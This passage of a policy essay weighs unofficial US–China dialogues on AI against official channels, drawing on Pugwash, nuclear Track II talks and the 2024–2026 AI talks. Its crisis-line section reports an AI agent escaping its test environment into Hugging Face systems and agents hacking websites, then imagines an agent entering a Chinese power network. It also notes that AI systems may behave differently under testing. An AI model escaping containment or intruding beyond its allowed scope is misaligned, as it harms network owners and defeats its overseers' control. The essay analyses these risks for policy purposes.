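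Historians also have to be careful because participants wrote part of the record. Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders of Pugwash, wrote many works about it. Evangelista gained access to a 1972 report in which the head of the Soviet group credited Pugwash proposals with several treaties, but the report was meant to persuade the Soviet government to keep supporting the group. A Pugwash Newsletter (1964) stated that there was "little doubt" that discussions at the conferences had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal, citing as partial evidence similar ideas in the official talks. People make the same weak argument about AI statements. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) adds that the group's private meetings and complicated organisation make it hard to study.

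Governments on both sides also tried to control the scientists. The Chinese government used its delegation to pursue state interests, although Pugwash expected scientists to attend as individuals. In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade some American arms control advisers from meeting Soviet scientists separately under Pugwash's auspices. Lodovica Clavarino, one of the historians in the 2019 forum, concludes that scientists might change a government's policy, but that a government might also use them to promote it.

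### The US–China nuclear dialogue

The closest precedent for the AI dialogues is an unofficial US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons that began around 2004. Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, organised the American side. The dialogue stopped because the first Trump administration withdrew its funding in 2019, according to Reuters' *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024). The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which relies on private foundations for funding, held its first round in October 2019.

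After the pandemic the participants met again to discuss energy and broader security questions, but they did not return to nuclear weapons in detail until March 2024. About half a dozen American scholars and former officials then met for two days in a Shanghai hotel with Chinese analysts, some of them retired military officers. The meeting stayed private until June, when The Japan Times (2024) and other newspapers reported it.

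The Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. David Santoro of Pacific Forum said the Chinese delegates were convinced China would win without using nuclear weapons. The delegates also said China still promised never to use them first and did not want to match the American arsenal. But they would not discuss the details of China's build-up, which worried the Pentagon.

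The American government was going to receive a report, but it is unclear what officials could have learned from it. A Chinese analyst can repeat the official policy with confidence but may not know what military planners intend. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that unofficial talks could be beneficial but could not replace formal negotiations, partly because China restricts knowledge of these subjects to small groups within its government. William Alberque, an analyst who was not at the meeting, thought Beijing had no pressing reason to negotiate because secrecy helped it offset American nuclear superiority.

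The official channel was hardly working by then. Kuramitsu (2023) reports in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* that officials met on 6 November 2023, for the first time in nearly five years, but reached no specific result and set no date for another meeting. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussions about a new round. It blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, a grievance that discussing nuclear doctrine could not have removed. Four months after the Shanghai meeting, the unofficial dialogue had neither brought the officials back together nor given China a reason to keep the channel open.

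Scholars and former officials kept discussing the subject unofficially after the Taiwan dispute stopped the official talks. Santoro said Pacific Forum was planning more discussions for 2025, and the separate group of former officials discussed nuclear strategy in Jiaxing that April, nine months after the suspension. A funding cut had earlier closed an unofficial dialogue for five years.

### When unofficial talks helped

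These cases suggest that unofficial talks are more useful when someone at the meeting can reach a leader, the participants are working on a technical question whose answer both sides can check, and officials are already negotiating on the subject. An idea is likely to receive serious attention under these conditions, but it may still fail. The black-box proposal met all three and did not get into the treaty.

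| Dialogue | Access to leaders | Checkable technical question | Official negotiation on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, October 1962 | Yes, in both countries | No | Yes, by letter |
| Pugwash black boxes, 1962–1963 | Yes, especially in Moscow | Yes | Yes |
| Pacific Forum, March 2024 | A report to Washington; unclear in Beijing | No | Stalled |
| Brookings–Tsinghua, May 2024 to September 2026 | Good in Washington until January 2025; through state institutions in China | Partly, on definitions and testing | None |
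| IDAIS, May 2024 to September 2026 | Meetings with senior Chinese officials | Partly, on verification | None |

For the two AI series, the lack of official negotiations probably mattered most. Khrushchev could use the Pugwash idea immediately because he was already exchanging letters about a test ban. When the IDAIS scientists called for an international body and early-warning thresholds in Venice in September 2024, no American and Chinese officials were meeting to discuss AI risks. Either government could still adopt some of these ideas at home, but it had no regular session in which to propose them to the other. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) similarly argues that scientists can make discussions of AI safety less political, but that the value of their exchanges depends on how their findings enter policymaking. The return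 of official talks in September 2026 gives the dialogues an opening they had lacked for more than two years.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the seismometer. Other countries can detect an underground explosion without the cooperation of the government responsible, but they can't detect a dangerous ability in an AI system this way. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to test for it, and the system may behave differently when it is being tested. Seismology was already a working science when the scientists at Pugwash argued about how many instruments to install. AI researchers are still developing the tests and verification methods they would need to have a similar argument.

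### Companies instead of states

The Cold War comparison fails most clearly on who controls the technology. In 1962 governments owned the weapons and carried out the tests, so Kennedy and Khrushchev could each have ordered their own country's tests to stop. Penney, one of the scientists Khrushchev credited with the black boxes, had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb. Companies now build most advanced AI systems, so an American president who accepted a limit on them would need a law or the companies' consent to carry it out.

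Gardels argues that corporate spending and national security fears have moved control of AI to "the most ambitious and least cautious", while the scientists who founded the field worry about its dangers. He hopes their moral authority can make up for this. The Pugwash precedent is not encouraging. Its black-box proposal advanced when a head of government found it useful, and stalled when Kennedy's own experts disagreed with the scientists about the details. Moral authority may have even less effect on a company whose competitors are about to release a better product.

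The difference is smaller in China. Guest and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the Beijing Academy of AI, which later co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting, was a leading developer with funding from the central and city governments, and that the United States arguably had nothing like it. One Chinese participant may therefore be close to both the government and a developer, while the American side needs former officials to reach the government and company staff to reach developers. Few staff of American AI companies have signed the IDAIS statements.

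Private control of AI gives unofficial dialogues a way to influence practice that Pugwash never had. Governments controlled hydrogen bomb tests, so physicists could not have stopped them by persuading a company. An AI company can adopt a safety test or delay a release without waiting for a treaty, so ideas its researchers bring home from a dialogue can have an effect even while the two governments are not talking. But the company can also drop the practice whenever it becomes expensive, and a competitor in the other country cannot confirm that the company ever followed it.

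## Official tasks left undone between 2024 and 2026

American and Chinese officials held one session on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and their presidents did not agree to restart the talks until May 2026. Unofficial dialogues continued throughout those two years, with five rounds between the Brookings–Tsinghua teams and three IDAIS meetings. If such dialogues can replace an official channel, two years was enough time for scholars to do some of the work officials would otherwise have done, and there should be evidence of it.

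### The Geneva talks

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegation asked Washington to reverse its tightening limits on technology exports and suggested joint research and development. Beijing also wanted the United Nations to have more say over AI rules, partly to stop American companies and the American government from dominating them. The American delegation wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither side had much to offer the other, because Washington saw its chip controls as a national security measure and did not want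 to help develop Chinese technology. The governments announced no decisions and issued no joint statement, though both said they were satisfied to have exchanged views.

Hass was harsher, calling the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast. He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. He was not in the delegation, and China-US Focus describes months of preparation. The two accounts could both be right if officials spent those months arranging the meeting without agreeing on its purpose.

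The dialogue Hass helped lead had gone through nine rounds by then, and in April he and Kahl had published an essay on the common ground the experts had found. This did not prevent the mismatch in Geneva. The teams had mostly worked on military terms and crisis scenarios, which were little help in an argument about chip exports. They also had no say over the official agenda, which only the two governments could have agreed on beforehand.

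The newsletter aisafetychina gives a more favorable account of the Geneva talks, crediting them with the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons that November. But Chinese officials reportedly rejected the idea in Geneva, so the talks were at most an early step. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said that June that Washington wanted to continue, according to China-US Focus, but no second session followed. He thought the two governments could compare how they align advanced AI systems with human values.

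### What a government channel does

A government channel lets one state tell another its position, warn it of an incident, share protected information, make commitments, and order its own agencies to follow up. The table compares these tasks with what unofficial dialogues are known to have done between May 2024 and May 2026.

| Task | Closest that unofficial dialogues came | Did any dialogue do it? |
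|---|---|---|
| State an authoritative position | Experts explained how their governments think and reported back to officials | No |
| Warn of an incident | Experts rehearsed crises and held a workshop on early warning | No known case |
| Exchange protected information | Experts compared definitions and published research | No known case |
| Make commitments | Participants signed statements and recommendations in their own names | No |
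| Order agencies to act | Participants asked governments and companies to act | No |

Some of these answers follow from the definition of Track II, since nobody expects scholars to announce policy, make promises for a state or give orders to an agency. The deniability that Edelman values also means that a listener can never be sure a government backs what a scholar says.

Private experts can pass on warnings, so the record on warnings is more informative. No dialogue is known to have passed one on, but there is also no known AI incident from those two years that one government needed to warn the other about. A discreet warning that worked might also never have become public.

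Organisers had good reasons to keep protected information out of their meetings, but officials might not have shared much of it either. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that official AI talks would give Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its failures and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read her remarks would have a good reason to disclose less.

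Opening an official channel does not guarantee that all five tasks get done. In Geneva, the governments stated their positions but announced no commitments. According to Xiao, Beijing had not set out a public agenda for the talks by early September 2026, more than three months after the presidents agreed to restart them. That left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

The lapse did not cut off trade, military or embassy contacts, so an official with an urgent warning about AI could have reached someone on the other side. But neither government had an office to receive such warnings, and the two had not agreed on what an AI incident was.

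### An American AI agent in a Chinese network

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks on computers by itself. The agent escapes its test environment and enters the network of a Chinese electricity company. The company's engineers see an intrusion from American servers and cannot tell whether it is an accident, a crime or an attack by the US government.

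Parts of this have already happened. In 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao notes that a Chinese open-source model helped contain the agent. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by the newspaper, wrote in November that if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

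Through Track II, the warning starts with whoever at the laboratory happens to know someone in China. An employee who has attended a dialogue might email a professor at Tsinghua. The laboratory's lawyers may well object, because the email would admit to a break-in and reveal what an unreleased system can do. If the employee sends it anyway, the professor has to read it, believe it and work out whom to tell. The professor may know people in the foreign ministry, but the people who can disconnect the agent work for the electricity company or network security agencies.

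A Chinese official who receives the message will want to know whether the US government confirms it, and neither the professor nor the employee can say. A state that wanted to disguise an attack could send the same message through the same deniable contact. The official will also want to know whether American intelligence agencies are exploiting the break-in, and nobody in the email chain can promise that they are not.

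The warning might still help. The employee could send technical details that help the company find the agent sooner. Chinese experts who had worked through a similar scenario with Americans could tell officials that such accidents happen, and suggest what evidence would distinguish an accident from an attack. That could make an innocent explanation believable before anyone retaliates, but only if the right people know each other and read their email in time.

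With an official line, the laboratory tells the US government, whose duty officer contacts a designated office in China. The officer says that Washington knows about the intrusion, did not order it, and has told the laboratory to shut the agent down. The Chinese office can alert the electricity company, ask for the laboratory's records, and call back an hour later if the agent is still active. Washington could be lying here too, but it has made an official claim that Beijing can check and hold against it later.

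The official line fails if the laboratory does not report the problem or does not know about it. OpenAI took about a week to establish that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to its technical report. Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then. In the hypothetical case, the Chinese government might know about the intrusion days before the American government had anything to tell it. The line would still be useful, because China could call first and ask.

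The governments would also have to agree on when to use the line. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Xiao recommends starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building them into a fuller crisis system later.

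Other US–China crisis lines have a discouraging record, which is why China-US Focus called an AI hotline "of questionable value" in 2024. The Pentagon said at the time that China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, did not take a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin after the balloon incident of February 2023. The two governments agreed that November to restore their military hotline but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If officials don't answer an AI hotline, emails between academics may be the only messages that get through.

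### The official dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new AI dialogue, but they left its purpose vague. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, according to aisafetychina. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests that Beijing had a wider range of safety problems in mind.

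Chinese experts quickly offered suggestions. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre that had hosted the Safe AI Forum in March, proposed exchanges on incident reporting, tests of AI models and ways to detect deepfakes. But she warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.

A new AI model may have done more than the unofficial dialogues to bring officials back to talks. In April the American company Anthropic released Mythos, which had unprecedented cyberattack capabilities, and concern rose at high levels in both countries, according to Chow. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited Mythos in an essay published on the day Trump arrived in Beijing. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave a different explanation, telling The Straits Times that Trump was willing to talk because he was confident the United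 States was ahead.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, alongside the trade talks. He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it and agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year, according to 聯合新聞網. The presidents confirmed both decisions in Washington later that week. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's text, quoted by The Straits Times, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to create a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House described the results in similar terms.

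Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That is still a fair description after the two statements, which record only a decision to set up a channel. Beijing, whose position had hardly changed since Geneva, also did not treat the new dialogue as the place to settle global rules. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

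The governments left the details for November. A Chinese source involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that there had been too little time to go further in September. In its article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account says officials should use the November talks to decide what counts as a major risk and what behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It says they should also agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, and on what happens if a government fails to report one.

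American specialists expected less. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for a regular dialogue and some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data they would need. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports all three views.

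Bessent gave the fullest public account of the American aims on 10 November, at a gala in New York held by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that each could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, also quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Participants in the committee's digital economy dialogue had asked for official talks on compatible safety tests in October 2025, but Bessent did not credit them with the idea.

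The preparations for the next session seem more thorough than those Hass described before Geneva. 聯合新聞網 reported that the teams had been in contact several times, in person and online, about the agenda, participants and topics. A Track II dialogue could not have done this work for them.

In September, Xiao had urged both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. But on 16 November, eleven days before the planned session, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

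Despite the quarrel, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

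Bessent was more specific that day, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The promise would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but it is hard to rely on when only one side has described it, even if the speaker is a cabinet secretary.

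The two militaries were working on crisis communication separately from the AI channel. Their working group on the subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). UA.News reported that the governments had also agreed in September to finish a memorandum on crisis prevention and communication. If an AI error involved a ship or an aircraft, these contacts might matter more than the AI channel. Neither outlet mentions a plan to connect the two.

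The second AI session was due on 27 November. No public account of it seems to have appeared by 4 December, so it is unclear whether the officials met. Neither government appears to have announced by then that the incident channel was working. More than six months after the Beijing summit, the official dialogue had produced position statements and some general commitments. Any warning of an incident would still have depended on arrangements the governments had not described.

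### Whether Track II filled the vacuum

Scott Kennedy of CSIS takes part in an unofficial dialogue on economics that includes AI, but he does not think unofficial talks can do the work of absent leaders. "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum", he told NPR in the KPBS report, a week before the Washington summit. No unofficial dialogue is known to have carried out any of a government channel's five tasks between 2024 and 2026, which supports his view.

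Kennedy also accepts the usual reply that such talks gain time and prepare for official ones. He said they give each side "a sort of road map" of the other's views and likely reactions. On this view, the scholars' job is to give officials something to start from when official talks resume, so it is unfair to judge them by whether they can warn or bind a government.

The claim that the dialogues bought time is almost impossible to test, because outsiders would have to know how relations would have developed without them. The two countries had no known AI crisis between May 2024 and May 2026, but there is no evidence that the dialogues prevented one.

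There is more evidence that the dialogues helped prepare for official talks. Yuyuan Tantian's topics for November include ranking risks and defining loss of control, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been working on both. The account also said it had spoken to core participants in the US–China Track II dialogue before publishing. People from the unofficial talks were therefore at least close to the discussion of what officials should do next. But any two governments that wanted an incident channel would need to define an incident, so officials might have chosen the same topics without the dialogues.

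Shanahan told NPR that his Chinese counterparts saw their country as an underdog in AI, but that he was hearing from them for the first time that the subject was "too important not to have these dialogues". If Chinese officials had come to agree, the governments would have found it easier to restart their talks. Shanahan did not say whether the people he met had persuaded anyone in Beijing.

The Geneva meeting is the main evidence against the reply. After nine rounds of preparation, the officials still had no shared agenda, and the experts could not make the officials use what they had been given. Unofficial groups also take their lead from governments. Beran said the National Committee would hold its next meeting within a couple of months and was considering how to use "whatever the two presidents say together" to start a discussion of AI. Sacks wanted the two governments to signal at a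 high level that their countries needed to work together on AI safety.

At the Brookings event, Chan said the official dialogue mattered even if it achieved little at first, because it gave people in China a "green light from the top" to start talking. Without that permission, Chinese experts may be reluctant to discuss sensitive problems even in private, so a lapse in the official dialogue could weaken the unofficial talks that are supposed to make up for it.
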